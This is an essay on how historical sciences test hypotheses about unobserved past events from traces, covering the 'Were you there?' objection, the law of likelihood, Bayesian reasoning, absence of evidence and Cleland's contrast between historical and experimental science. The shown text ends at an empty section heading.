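# Evidence from traces: testing hypotheses about past events nobody observed

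## What a trace is, and why inference from traces has been doubted

In the philosophy of science, a trace is something observable now that is, or may be, an effect of a past event. Fossils, ash beds, tree rings and the ruts in an old road are all traces. Geologists, palaeontologists and archaeologists depend on them because nobody observed most of the events they study. The US National Park Service, in its introduction to geology, calls such fields historical sciences, meaning disciplines that draw logical inferences about past phenomena. Philosophers have asked how those inferences work and whether they deserve the trust people give to experiments.

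A fist-sized rock on a hillside is black on one face and split by a network of fine cracks. Someone who picks it up might say that it comes from an old campfire. That remark involves four different things, which people easily confuse.

The rock, with its cracks and its black face, is the trace, and anyone can examine it. The past event is whatever happened to the rock. A historical hypothesis is a claim that a particular event or process happened in the past, such as "People lit a campfire here and the heat cracked this rock." The hypothesis is a sentence about the event, so it may be false, and a cautious speaker can weaken it to "something heated this rock." Auxiliary assumptions are the further claims that a hypothesis needs before it implies anything about what we should observe. The campfire hypothesis gives us reason to expect a rock like this one only if stone of this kind cracks at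 campfire temperatures, soot can last on it for as long as it has lain there, and no flood has since carried it in from somewhere else.

These assumptions are easy to overlook until an expected trace fails to turn up. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, applies the term to any assumption whose falsity could save a hypothesis after a failed prediction. Her history of the dinosaur extinction contains a good example. An asteroid large enough to cause the extinction should have left a crater, but the prediction that geologists would find one also assumed that the crater had survived. As they began to look, geologists generally admitted that failing to find it would not count heavily against the impact, because the Earth's active geology might have obliterated it.

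That kind of excuse is reasonable here, but elsewhere someone free to drop any assumption could use it to keep any hypothesis. The remedy is to check the assumptions separately. Archaeologists call the most important group of them "middle-range theory", meaning theory that explains how a past event could have led to what we find now. Currie, in *Scientific Knowledge & the Deep Past*, traces the term to the archaeologist Lewis Binford. Jeffares, in *Testing Times*, argues that well-tested regularities secure this link between past and present, but that scientists have to fit them to the peculiarities of the past and to the decay of the evidence. For the rock, that means heating similar stones in a kiln to see how they crack, and then working out what thousands of winters would do to the cracked stones.

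### Three accounts of a trace

Reinhard (2025), in *From Stromatolites to Martian Leopard Spots*, distinguishes three accounts of what makes the rock a trace of the fire. On the causal account, which she takes from Cleland, a trace is an effect of a past cause. On the informational account, which she takes from the philosopher Derek Turner, a trace carries information about a past event. On Currie's account, which Reinhard calls evidentiary, a trace must lie directly downstream of the event in the chain of causes, and we must have enough background knowledge connecting the two for the trace to serve as evidence.

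The accounts agree about easy cases but disagree about harder ones. Suppose a campfire did crack the rock, but on a slope where frost eventually cracks every stone in much the same way. The cracks are an effect of the fire, so they satisfy the causal account. But they carry almost no information about the fire, because the rock would probably look the same if nobody had lit one there.

Suppose that the same rock contains iron minerals. Strong heating erases its magnetisation, and as the rock cools it is magnetised again in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at that time and place. Frost has no such effect. The magnetisation therefore carried information about the heating for thousands of years before any physicist understood the effect, but on Currie's account it became a trace only once somebody could connect it with heat.

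Something similar has happened with real fossils. In *Making Prehistory* (2007), Turner gave the colours of the dinosaurs as an example of what we will never know, arguing that fossilisation destroys the evidence. By 2010 palaeontologists had inferred the colours of a few feathered dinosaurs from microscopic pigment bodies in their fossil feathers. Earlier researchers had mistaken these bodies for bacteria. The fossils already contained the information, but palaeontologists needed new background knowledge to infer colour from it.

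An effect of the event can be used to test hypotheses, then, only if somebody can tell it from what other causes would have left. Another problem for the causal account, and for Currie's, which includes a causal condition, is that whether the rock is a trace of a campfire depends on whether there was a campfire, which is the matter in dispute. The definition at the start includes the words "or may be" so that people can call the rock a trace before they have settled what cracked it.

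Reinhard's own objection is that all the existing accounts consider only the effects of the event under investigation. Her main case is the Strelley Pool Formation in Western Australia, where rocks about 3.4 billion years old contain layered structures that look like stromatolites, the formations that microbes build up by trapping sediment. Processes without life can produce similar layers. But geochemists found that rare-earth elements in the surrounding rocks have a distribution like that of modern shallow seawater, where stromatolite-building microbes still live. That distribution is a trace of the sea rather than an effect of the microbes, but it bears on whether microbes were there because a shallow sea would have given them somewhere to live.

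*Direct and Circumstantial Traces* (Reinhard, 2025) calls such evidence a circumstantial trace. A circumstantial trace shares a common cause with the event in question and supports an inference to that event through an intermediate step. Reinhard compares it to a witness who did not see the robbery but saw the defendant in the shop beforehand. The comparison seems right, and it shows how much background knowledge the extra step requires. Someone has to establish both that the chemistry indicates a shallow sea and that a shallow sea makes microbes more likely.

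### "Were you there?"

All of this assumes that present-day objects can test claims about the past, which some people deny. TalkOrigins' *Claim CA221* (2003), an entry in a catalogue of replies to creationist arguments, traces the slogan "Were you there?" to a 1989 article by the creationist Ken Ham. *What Is Science?* (2012), from Ham's organisation Answers in Genesis, makes the same point at more length. It separates "operational science", which tests and repeats experiments in the present, from "origins science", which reconstructs the past. Under this division, the claim that a fossil was dug up in Montana belongs to operational science, while the claim that it is 65 million years old belongs to origins science. Ham writes that historical science is "not directly observable, testable, or repeatable", in a passage reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *Ken Ham vs. Dawkins* (2015).

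The argument does not need the theology, and Cleland quotes Henry Gee, an editor of *Nature*, to much the same effect. The argument starts with an experimenter who wants to know what fire does to stone and can light a fire and watch. For the rock on the hillside, only the cracks remain. Nobody can compare them with the event that made them, or repeat that event, since a new fire would be a different one. The rule that heat cracks stone comes from fires that someone watched, and applying it to an unwatched fire means assuming that things went the same way then, which nobody saw. The story's fit with the rock doesn't help, because whoever made up the story had already seen the rock. The argument concludes that nothing anyone observes now can test a claim about the cause.

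Even Ham's critics find part of this plausible. Masthay, a physical chemist who contributed to a series of posts examining Ham's distinction, grants that knowledge of ancient things is less certain than knowledge of modern ones, and calls this common sense.

But the argument would also rule out observations that Ham accepts, because those too reach us as later effects of their causes. When a chemist reads 80 degrees off a thermometer, heat has already flowed from the flask into the bulb, the liquid has expanded, and light has travelled from the column to her eye. She sees the column and infers the temperature of the flask. An astronomer who photographs a star a thousand light years away records light that left it a thousand years ago, and the star may have changed a good deal since. *History*, a page by jimrandomh and Ravid on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky's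 more general point that seeing an event means receiving photons from it, and that a causal chain connects those photons to the event, just as one connects a history book to the events it describes.

Experiments, too, are over by the time anyone uses their results, and what remains is a file or a notebook. Following the philosopher Sabina Leonelli, Currie concludes that experimental data are themselves traces of past experiments. Leonelli points out that these traces are easily lost or corrupted, for example when a hard disk fails, someone writes a misleading annotation, or a postdoc changes jobs. The blog Righting America asks where "the past" is supposed to begin, and whether someone who makes a measurement today must start over tomorrow.

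Testimony is the most telling case, because Answers in Genesis recommends it as the best way to reconstruct the past. A witness's statement is itself an effect of what happened. In Reinhard's diagram of the robbery, an arrow runs from the crime to the testimony, which is more probable if the crime took place. That link depends on the witness's eyesight, memory and honesty, and a written record also depends on scribes and copyists. Answers in Genesis holds that the Bible records the account of a witness who cannot lie. This is an auxiliary assumption about how the event led to the text, a process that nobody alive today observed.

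So anyone who asks "Were you there?" faces a dilemma. If a claim can't be tested when nobody observed the cause, then claims about last week's experiment are as untestable as claims about dinosaurs, and the objection becomes scepticism about the whole past, which is much broader than Ham wants. But if some chains of effects are reliable enough to use, then the lack of a witness isn't enough to rule out inferring that there was a campfire.

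Claims about the past can conflict with present observations. When Ham debated the science educator Bill Nye in 2014, Nye cited ice cores with, by his count, more than 680,000 annual layers. Physics Today's *Creationist Ken Ham charges science has been hijacked by secularists* reports his reasoning that a literal reading of Genesis would require well over a hundred cycles of winter and summer every year, which someone would surely have noticed. This assumes that each layer takes a year to form. Ham could dispute that assumption, but he would then be arguing about how ice accumulates, and it would no longer matter who was there. Accounts of the past are also not always fitted to evidence already in hand. Geologists proposed the asteroid impact before they found the Chicxulub crater, which is about the right size and age.

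This answer leaves open how reliable any particular chain from cause to trace is. TalkOrigins suggests replacing "Were you there?" with "How do you know?", which can be hard to answer well. Traces decay, and the processes that made them may have no close counterpart today. People also affect which traces survive and in what condition. Currie describes how, as late as 2006, the published literature covered only four *Triceratops* specimens that were not adults. Young skulls are brittle and survive less often, but collectors had also passed over small ones as incomplete or undesirable. Museums had restored many of the skulls they did have, or assembled them from several animals. The collections were therefore not a fair sample of the living herds, and partly reflected collectors' preferences.

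Age alone is a poor guide to how much evidence survives. The background radiation left over from the big bang is plentiful, while the data from an experiment run last year may be gone. Masthay's common-sense view is probably right on average, but that doesn't settle whether to believe a claim about a particular rock.

### Probability before and after the evidence

Since reliability comes in degrees, philosophers usually discuss it in terms of probability. A probability here is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident a person may reasonably be that a claim is true, with 1 meaning certainty. A conditional probability, written P(A|B), is the probability of claim A supposing that claim B is true.

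The order of the two letters matters. Suppose nine in ten stones from campfires crack. The probability of cracks given a campfire is then 0.9, but the probability of a campfire given cracks need not be. On the frosty slope, where nearly every stone cracks anyway, a cracked stone is hardly more likely than any other to have come from a fire. This 0.9 is a likelihood, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. A principle called the law of likelihood uses likelihoods to determine which of two hypotheses an observation favours.

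Getting from there to the probability of the campfire itself requires a prior, which is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is taken into account. The probability afterwards is called the posterior. Priors come from whatever else people know. If the blackened rock was on the floor of a cave full of stone tools, a campfire was probable before anyone looked at the cracks, but on an island that no human had reached, the same cracks in the same kind of stone would leave a campfire very improbable.

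A person's prior also depends on which evidence they have already used. At Strelley Pool, a geologist who has learned from the rare-earth elements that the site was a shallow sea can use the resulting posterior as the prior when considering the shape of the layers. The structures at Isua in Greenland, roughly 3.7 billion years old, are much disputed, and Reinhard reports that critics see no evidence there of the shallow water that stromatolite-building microbes prefer. Two geologists could agree on how probable such layers are with and without microbes, and still disagree about whether microbes made them, because only one of them thinks there was a shallow sea.

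## When a trace favours one hypothesis over another

Some philosophers and statisticians think that the part of the Isua dispute on which both geologists agree, the probability of such layers with microbes and without them, is all that the layers contribute as evidence. They rely on the law of likelihood, on which an observation E favours hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 exactly when E is more probable if H1 is true than if H2 is true:

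P(E|H1) > P(E|H2)

The philosopher Ian Hacking put the law of likelihood forward under that name in 1965, according to Sober's *The probabilistic turn*. Many people who accept the law also use the likelihood ratio, P(E|H1) divided by P(E|H2), to measure how strongly E favours H1. A hostile blog post, *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), cites the statistician Richard Royall for this measure, but says he generally confines the law to simple statistical hypotheses, which assign each possible observation a definite probability. This restriction seriously limits the law's use in studying the past, because few historical hypotheses assign such probabilities.

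To use invented numbers for the cracked rock on the hillside, suppose that a stone of this kind has a probability of 0.8 of cracking in this way if it lay in a campfire, and 0.4 if lightning struck it. The cracks then favour the campfire over lightning by 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1. The two likelihoods add up to 1.2. They don't have to add up to 1, because each is the probability of the cracks under a different hypothesis.

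A trace can favour one hypothesis over another even when it is very improbable under both. Sober gives a case in which an observation has a probability of 0.001 under one hypothesis and 0.000001 under the other. The observation favours the first hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, which is one reason why a low likelihood doesn't refute a hypothesis by itself.

### Favouring a hypothesis and believing it

Now suppose that lightning often strikes this hillside and people have rarely camped there. Before anyone looks at the cracks, the campfire has a prior of 0.1 and lightning a prior of 0.9. (These numbers are also invented, and they leave out every other cause.) Out of 100 such stones, ten lay in campfires, and eight of those cracked. Lightning struck the other 90, and 36 of those cracked. Eight of the 44 cracked stones came from campfires, so the probability that a cracked stone lay in a campfire is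 8/44, or about 18%.

The general rule behind this sum is Bayes's theorem, P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). If we write it out once for each hypothesis and divide one line by the other, P(E) cancels:

P(H1|E) / P(H2|E) = [P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

The ratio of the posteriors is the likelihood ratio times the ratio of the priors. Here that is 2 × 1/9, or 2 to 9, which again gives the campfire a probability of 2/11, or 18%. The cracks have nearly doubled that probability, but lightning is still more likely. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the campfire is more likely than lightning only if its prior was above one third.

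"The trace favours H1" and "we should believe H1" are different claims, though people often confuse them. In Sober's medical example, a patient whose prior probability of tuberculosis is 0.001 tests positive. The test comes out positive for 96% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it, so the result favours tuberculosis by 48 to 1, but the patient's probability of having it is still under 5%.

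The law of likelihood can seem wrong when evidence favours a hypothesis that nobody would believe. If someone deals you an ace, then under the law, the ace favours the hypothesis that the whole deck is aces over the hypothesis that the deck is normal, by 1 to 4/52, or 13 to 1. Sober's reply, which he takes from the statistician A. W. F. Edwards, is that your doubts about the all-ace deck come from what you knew before you saw the card, while the law covers only what the card adds. Sober concedes that "favours" has other uses in ordinary English, as when a forecaster says that conditions favour snow and means that snow is probable. Sober therefore treats the law as a stipulation that names the only way new evidence can change the relative probabilities of two hypotheses.

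### From similarity to common ancestry

Sober has applied the law to the question of whether different species share a common ancestor. He finds one argument so often in Darwin's *Origin of Species* that he calls it "modus Darwin": two species are similar, therefore they share an ancestor. Helgeson (2016), in *Modus Darwin Reconsidered*, sets out Sober's defence of this argument before attacking it.

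The defence starts with a trait that has only two states, such as having wings or lacking them, and two species that are in the same state. Under the common-ancestry hypothesis, both lineages start from a single species, and so in the same state. Under the separate-ancestry hypothesis, they go back to different origins of life, and chance sets each lineage's starting state independently. Under both hypotheses, a lineage has a small probability of switching state in each small step of time, and that probability depends only on its current state. Darwin's main opponents believed in separate creation without evolution, but Sober lets the separate lineages evolve as well, so that the two hypotheses differ only in how the lineages began.

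Suppose that the two starting states are equally probable and that each lineage has a probability of 0.1 of ending in a different state from the one it started in. Under common ancestry, the two species match if both lineages kept their state or both changed, so the probability of a match is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. Under separate ancestry, it is 0.5. A match therefore favours common ancestry by 0.82 to 0.5, or 1.64 to 1, and a mismatch favours separate ancestry by 0.5 to 0.18, or about 2.8 to 1.

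Sober proved that the direction doesn't depend on numbers like these. The reason takes only a little algebra. Let p be the probability that a lineage starts with wings. Let a be the probability that a lineage ends with wings if it started with them, and b the probability that it ends with wings if it started without. The probability of a match is then higher under common ancestry than under separate ancestry by

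2p(1 − p)(a − b)²

which is never negative. It is zero only if every lineage was bound to start in the same state, or if the starting state makes no difference to the final one. For lineages that change slowly over a finite time, neither holds.

The formula also explains why some similarities are poor evidence. Suppose that natural selection pushes every swimming animal towards a streamlined body, so that a lineage ends up streamlined with a probability of 0.95 if it started that way and 0.9 if it didn't. If the two starting states are equally probable, a match between two lineages favours common ancestry by only about 1.001 to 1. Darwin wrote that adaptive characters are "almost valueless" to someone classifying species, and Sober reads him as making the same point.

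Real comparisons involve many traits. Sober multiplies their likelihood ratios, which assumes that the traits evolve independently. Helgeson says this assumption is certainly false, though biologists who reconstruct family trees from genes routinely make a similar one.

Helgeson's main objections concern traits with more than two states. Most traits, such as the length of a bone, come in degrees, and two species rarely match exactly. Which hypothesis the evidence favours then depends on details that didn't matter in Sober's proof. In one of Helgeson's calculations, a bone measures 1 centimetre in one species and 4 in the other. If bones of this type can be anywhere from 1 to 10 centimetres long, the difference of 3 barely favours either hypothesis. If the range is 1 to 5, the same bones favour separate ancestry, and if it is 1 to 15, they favour common ancestry. This is because a wider range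 makes large differences more probable for lineages that started in unrelated places, but hardly changes their probability for lineages that started together. The range of possible lengths is presumably wider than the range found in animals that have evolved so far, and Helgeson sees no way of fixing it that isn't arbitrary.

The significance of a difference between two species also depends on how long their lineages have had to change. If they have had almost no time, two species with a common ancestor should still be nearly identical, so even a small difference is strong evidence for separate ancestry. Over a longer period, the same difference can favour common ancestry. Darwin's contemporaries had little idea how long the period was. Respectable estimates of the age of the geological eras differed by a factor of more than a hundred, yet naturalists were growing steadily more confident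 of common ancestry.

Helgeson concludes that Darwin instead argued from greater similarity to more recent common ancestry. The capybara, coypu, agouti and viscacha resemble one another more than they resemble anything else, and all live in South America. The beaver and muskrat are somewhat less like them and live further away. We should expect this pattern if more similar species separated more recently and have had less time to disperse, but it would be hard to explain if each species had been created independently. The remark about adaptive characters also fits this reading, since it comes from a chapter on classification, where the rival hypotheses are different family trees that all assume a common ancestor.

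Comparisons between family trees avoid both difficulties. Every tree starts its species from a single point, so the range of possible bone lengths doesn't affect the comparison. Helgeson also calculated the likelihoods of three rival trees over a wide range of timescales and found that their ranking never changed. The ranking can change, however, if evolution sped up in some branches but not others, which is a problem for biologists today.

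The objection about time is much weaker now that biologists can estimate rates of change from molecular data with some confidence. The objection about range is more serious. The hypothesis of separate ancestry doesn't by itself specify where the separate lineages started, so the observed difference has no definite probability under it without an added assumption about their starting points. This doesn't undermine Sober's result for two-state traits, because that result holds for any starting distribution that leaves both states possible.

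### When the trace is missing

Mismatches favoured separate ancestry because matches favoured common ancestry, and the same holds for any observation that may or may not turn up. Suppose that finding E would favour H1 over H2, so that P(E|H1) is greater than P(E|H2). The probability of not finding E is 1 minus the probability of finding it. Subtracting the larger number from 1 leaves the smaller remainder, so

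P(not E|H1) < P(not E|H2)

and not finding E favours H2 over H1. Anyone who accepts the law of likelihood must therefore reject the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", at least if they take it literally. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls a version of this result the risk principle, because nobody can run a test that might support a hypothesis without also risking a result that counts against it. He has in mind a search that somebody completed. If the expedition's truck broke down on the way to the fossil beds, its empty crates favour nothing.

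Finding a trace and failing to find it can differ greatly in strength as evidence. Suppose an expedition is looking for a fossil intermediate in form between two living species, and the probability of finding one is 0.01 if the species share an ancestor and 0.001 if they do not (these numbers are invented). A find favours common ancestry by 10 to 1. A failure favours separate ancestry by 0.999 to 0.99, or about 1.01 to 1, so it would take more than 250 independent failures to cancel one find. Someone who began with the two hypotheses at 50% each would move to 91% for common ancestry after a find, and to 49.8% after a failure.

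Sober's view of gaps in the fossil record is essentially that a missing fossil is very weak evidence against common ancestry. If evolution is gradual, two species with a common ancestor must have had intermediates between them, so proof that no intermediate ever lived would be devastating to the claim that they share an ancestor. Failing to find a fossil of one makes little difference, because most animals leave no fossils. Sober therefore considers the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" strictly false, but harmless in cases like this, where the absence is almost no evidence at all.

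Strevens is not satisfied with this reading, which has the statisticians who print the slogan on T-shirts proclaiming something they know to be false. He suggests that they mean "objective evidence", and by objective he means that investigators can agree on the likelihood ratio. His argument is easiest to follow if we split the probability of a find into two parts. Let d be the probability that an expedition finds a fossil of some particular intermediate form, given that the form existed. Under common ancestry the form certainly existed, so the probability of a find is d. Under separate ancestry, suppose that the form had a probability of 0.1 of existing anyway, which makes the probability of a find 0.1 × d. The likelihood ratio for a find is d divided by 0.1 × d, which is 10 whatever d may be. For a failure, d doesn't cancel:

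| Probability of finding the fossil if the form existed (invented) | A find favours common ancestry by | A failure favours separate ancestry by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 to 1 | 1.0009 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 to 1 | 1.009 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 to 1 | 9.1 to 1 |

The value of d depends on where the animal lived, what ate it, how its bones might have been buried, and whether they lie where the expedition will dig. Investigators will disagree about all of that, so they can agree that a find is good evidence but disagree about whether a failure to find anything is significant. Strevens thinks that agreeing only on which hypothesis the evidence favours is of very little use, because it gives no way to choose between concluding that the animal probably never existed and concluding that we haven't looked nearly hard enough.

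He offers this as an interpretation of the slogan and does not defend the slogan itself. Taken strictly, the slogan would mean that only a complete search could provide scientific evidence that something did not exist, which he calls "a rather extreme doctrine". The table suggests a more moderate position. If investigators agree that d is at least 0.5, because close relatives of the animal are common in the same beds, they must also agree that a failure counts by at least 1.9 to 1, even if they disagree about the exact value of d. Strevens himself treats objectivity as a matter of degree.

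Geologists were arguing about whether missing traces count as evidence before philosophers took up the question. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to an 1895 paper about boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Henry Howorth had proposed that Danish pirates brought some of them as anchors. If a glacier had carried them, he asked, where was the ridge of debris it would have left at its furthest edge? Thomas Sheppard replied that geologists might already have identified one, and that the glacier could have existed even without it. He supported the second point with the slogan, which he attributed to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

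Two years later Bell argued from absence himself. Some geologists thought that the land had been under the sea and that drifting ice had dropped the boulders as it melted. Bell objected that a sea that large would have left marks in innumerable places across the country. There were hardly any, and he rejected the idea that later glaciers had scraped them away. His argument was consistent with Sheppard's warning, because a glacier may well leave no surviving ridge, but a sea would probably leave more than a few marks. Brewer cites Efraim Wallach's similar point that settlements produce so much durable, distinctive rubbish that archaeologists learn something from finding none.

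Brewer calls this the Probabilistic View, on which a missing trace is strong evidence only when we had good reason to expect it. The arithmetic supports this view, because failing to find a trace can count by 10 to 1 against a hypothesis only if the probability of finding it, if the hypothesis were true, was at least 0.9. Brewer argues that geologists who study the early Earth can rarely be that confident of finding a trace, yet they still argue from missing ones.

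Brewer's example is the dispute over when plate tectonics began. Many geologists think that blueschist, a type of rock, forms only where one plate slides beneath another. With a few disputed exceptions, blueschist and two other supposed signs of moving plates are less than about a billion years old. Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate tectonics started then. Others reply that older blueschist eroded, that a hotter Earth destroyed it by recycling its crust faster, or that plates can move without producing it. Brewer defends Stern's inference with what he calls the Pragmatic View. On this view, geologists should treat the absence of older blueschist as evidence because doing so gives them a reason to investigate the auxiliary assumptions, such as whether erosion affects all three signs equally. If they dismissed the absence as negligible, they might never investigate those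 assumptions.

That is a good reason to do the research, but it isn't obviously a reason to think that the plates weren't moving. A detective may follow up a weak lead because nobody has a better one, but the lead is still weak. Stern's arguments also fit the Probabilistic View better than Brewer allows. One is that other signs of moving plates survive from about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago, so signs from the period in between should have survived too. Stern is trying to show that we should expect to find the missing rocks if the plates were moving.

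Great age does not always defeat such an attempt either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blueschist had only a 1% chance of surviving at any one site, but there were 500 independent sites. The chance that none survived anywhere would be below 1%. The sites may not be independent, though, since a hotter Earth could have destroyed the rock everywhere at once. Brewer does seem right that geologists learn how strong the evidence from a missing trace is only after somebody has taken it seriously enough to check.

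### Likelihoodists and Bayesians

Bayesians see the law of likelihood as one part of Bayes's theorem. In their view, the purpose of collecting evidence is to work out how probable hypotheses are, and the likelihood ratio turns priors into posteriors. Likelihoodists, including Edwards and Royall, think that the law holds independently of Bayes's theorem and that scientists can often do without priors and posteriors.

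Likelihoodists avoid priors because priors are often hard to justify. When Arthur Eddington observed starlight bending during a solar eclipse, physicists took this as strong evidence for Einstein's general relativity over Newton's physics. Sober points out that nobody needed a prior for either theory to see that relativity made the observation more probable. The prior probability that a patient has tuberculosis can come from medical records, but there are no records of how often theories of gravity turn out to be true. Bayesians answer that people who start with different priors will come to agree if they share enough evidence. The theorem behind this answer is correct, but it concerns the infinite long run, and Sober notes that people may still disagree widely after any finite amount of evidence.

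Likelihoodists also refuse to assign a likelihood to a catch-all hypothesis, the claim that none of the listed explanations is true. "Nobody lit a campfire here" covers lightning, frost, wildfire and causes that nobody has thought of. Its likelihood is the average of the likelihoods of these causes, weighted by how probable each cause is if there was no campfire. Suppose the cracks have a probability of 0.4 given lightning, 0.9 given frost and 0.8 given a campfire. Someone who thinks frost is the more likely alternative might put the average at 0.85, while someone who favours lightning might put it at 0.45. The same cracks then lower the probability of a campfire for the first person and raise it for the second. Strevens says this is what opponents of Bayesianism find intolerable. For both people, the cracks still favour the campfire over lightning alone by 2 to 1.

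Sober describes the difference between Bayesianism and likelihoodism as one between private and public. Each of us needs posteriors to decide what to do, while scientists who publish results need something that colleagues with different priors can all accept. Brigandt's *Critical Notice*, a review of Sober's book *Evidence and Evolution*, reports that Sober is as willing to be a Bayesian as a likelihoodist, and that he sometimes prefers a method of estimating how well models will predict. Sober uses priors where good ones exist.

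The best-known complaint against likelihoodism is that it provides no rule for deciding what to believe. Gandenberger (2014) argues in *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* that an adequate method for science must include good rules about which hypotheses to commit ourselves to. He sets out minimal requirements for such a rule and proves that no rule based on likelihoods alone can meet them. For example, the rule "believe the hypothesis with the higher likelihood" would have us believe in the campfire even though its probability is only 18%. Requiring a higher likelihood ratio doesn't help much, because someone can always propose that a demon wanted the rock to have exactly these cracks. That hypothesis makes the cracks certain, though a hypothesis fitted to the evidence afterwards has problems of its own.

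*Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (Tokhadze 2022) rejects Gandenberger's argument and holds that, even without well-grounded priors, we can use a broadly likelihoodist approach to decide which of two hypotheses to be more confident of. That would be useful for theories of gravity. On the hillside we do have priors, and we should be more confident of lightning even though the cracks favour the campfire. A likelihoodist can also accept Gandenberger's conclusion and claim less. Sober presents likelihoodism as the more modest goal that remains when posteriors are out of reach, and being limited in this way doesn't make it wrong. Brigandt worries that scientists will in practice treat "the evidence favours H1" as advice to accept H1. Given how people read medical tests, he is probably right.

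Brigandt also reports the philosopher Branden Fitelson's objection to the law itself. An observation can guarantee that H2 is true without guaranteeing H1, yet be more probable under H1. If you learn that a card is a spade, for example, you know it is black. But "it is a spade" has a probability of 1 if the card is the ace of spades and only 0.5 if the card is black, so by the law it favours the ace of spades over black. This is absurd, but the two hypotheses are not rivals, since both can be true. If two hypotheses exclude each other, an observation that guarantees one has a probability of zero under the other, so the problem cannot arise. The law therefore seems safe if we apply it only to hypotheses that exclude each other.

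Vague hypotheses are a more practical difficulty, because many claims about the past are vague. Sober's example is intelligent design, understood as the claim that some intelligence somehow influenced the history of life at some point. Nobody can say how probable the human eye is on that hypothesis without specifying what the designer wanted and was able to do. Critics cannot use the panda's clumsy thumb against it either, since the designer may have wanted clumsy thumbs. Adding assumptions about the designer's aims would supply a likelihood, but Sober requires evidence for them that is independent of the design hypothesis and the features under discussion. Archaeologists who call a stone a tool can meet that requirement, because they know a good deal about what people want from stones and how they shape them.

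A likelihoodist can fairly reply that if a hypothesis has no likelihood, whoever stated it was too vague. But the campfire hypothesis is rather vague too. Suppose the probability of these cracks is 0.95 after a long, hot fire and 0.2 after a brief one. The figure of 0.8 for "a campfire" is then an average that holds only if four campfires in five were long and hot. If only one in five was, the average falls to 0.35, and the cracks favour lightning. Strevens makes the general point that a hypothesis seldom gives an observation a probability without auxiliary assumptions, and that if those are uncertain, the likelihood depends on their priors. To keep such priors out of the comparison between campfire and lightning, likelihoodists need evidence about the fires themselves, such as excavated hearths whose ash and baked soil indicate how long people in the area kept their fires burning.

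## Historical and experimental science

Henry Gee, the *Nature* editor mentioned earlier, wrote in 1999 that hypotheses about the remote past "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific". By that standard, the results of excavating a hearth are not science, because excavation is not an experiment. Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, calls Gee's claim the most trenchant criticism of historical science. Gee is right that nobody can rerun the Cretaceous in a laboratory, but his conclusion also assumes that only an experiment can test a hypothesis, which Cleland denies.

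### Two ways of testing

Textbooks often say, as the philosopher Karl Popper did, that scientists derive a risky prediction from a hypothesis and reject the hypothesis if the prediction fails. Cleland replies to Gee that experimenters seldom work this way, because a prediction may fail due to a contaminated sample or a broken instrument. If they did, Gee could complain that experimenters can at least refute their hypotheses, while historical scientists can't.

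Her toy example is the hypothesis that all copper expands when heated. An experimenter heats copper repeatedly while changing the other conditions. If a piece fails to expand, the experimenter looks for something that interfered, since the failure may be a false negative, a result that counts against a true hypothesis. If the copper expands, the experimenter keeps changing the conditions and at some point leaves out the heat, since the result may be a false positive, in which the copper would have expanded anyway.

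The Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, show what happens when experimenters can't continue the series. The landers injected a radioactively labelled nutrient solution into Martian soil, and the soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, as soil with microbes does on Earth. The planned check for a false positive was to heat the soil to 160 °C for three hours. This stopped the reaction, as if the heat had killed something. But a second dose of nutrients unexpectedly produced no new gas, and some of the gas from the first reaction began to disappear. Most scientists attributed the results to a reactive chemical in the soil, while two of the original investigators continued to insist that they had found life. Deciding between these explanations required new experiments designed in light of the results, but the landers could not perform them. Cleland concludes that the unit of experimental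 testing is a series of experiments, each building on the last.

Historical scientists usually begin with puzzling traces. They list several incompatible causes that might have produced them and search for what Cleland calls a smoking gun, a trace that shows that one hypothesis explains the whole body of evidence better than its rivals. In the dispute over whether continents move, the rival theory held that the Earth's crust moves only up and down, as the interior cools and shrinks. The smoking gun was a pattern that geophysicists found in the Atlantic sea floor, where bands of alternating magnetism lie symmetrically on both sides of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. We should expect such bands if new rock forms at the ridge and spreads outwards, but the shrinking-Earth theory had no good explanation for them.

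A smoking gun in this sense shows only that one hypothesis is better than the others under consideration, and a new hypothesis or trace can overturn that conclusion. Scientists also have to find the smoking gun, if there is one, among existing traces rather than produce it in an experiment.

### The asymmetry of overdetermination

Cleland thinks scientists use two methods because events are connected to their past and their future in different ways. Suppose a baseball breaks a bedroom window. Glass scatters all over the floor, and anyone could work out what happened from a few well-placed pieces. Someone who wanted to hide the accident would have to remove every piece separately, as well as the ball. Preventing it would have taken one step, such as not hitting the ball.

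The philosopher David Lewis argued that an event usually leaves many separate sets of later traces, each enough, given the laws of nature, to guarantee that the event happened, but seldom has many separately sufficient earlier causes. He called this the asymmetry of overdetermination. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, he used it to try to explain why the future seems to depend on the present in a way that the past does not. For example, if he had typed different words today, different words would be on the page tomorrow, but nobody can say with confidence how yesterday would have been different.

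Cleland illustrates the other direction, from causes to effects, with a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit alone was not enough to cause the fire, which also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinklers. Similarly, the condition an experimenter brings about is only part of the total cause of what follows, which is why she spends so much time on controls. A historical scientist reasons from effects back to causes. If many small sets of effects would each identify the cause, it makes sense to list the possible causes and look for one such set. Cleland concludes that each method suits the evidence available to its users, and that neither is inferior.

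Physicists disagree about where the asymmetry comes from. Broken windows don't reassemble themselves, which most physicists explain by the second law of thermodynamics, the tendency of physical systems to become more disordered. Ripples also spread outwards from a stone dropped in a pond and never converge on the middle. Cleland's argument depends only on such processes running one way.

### The asteroid and the extinction

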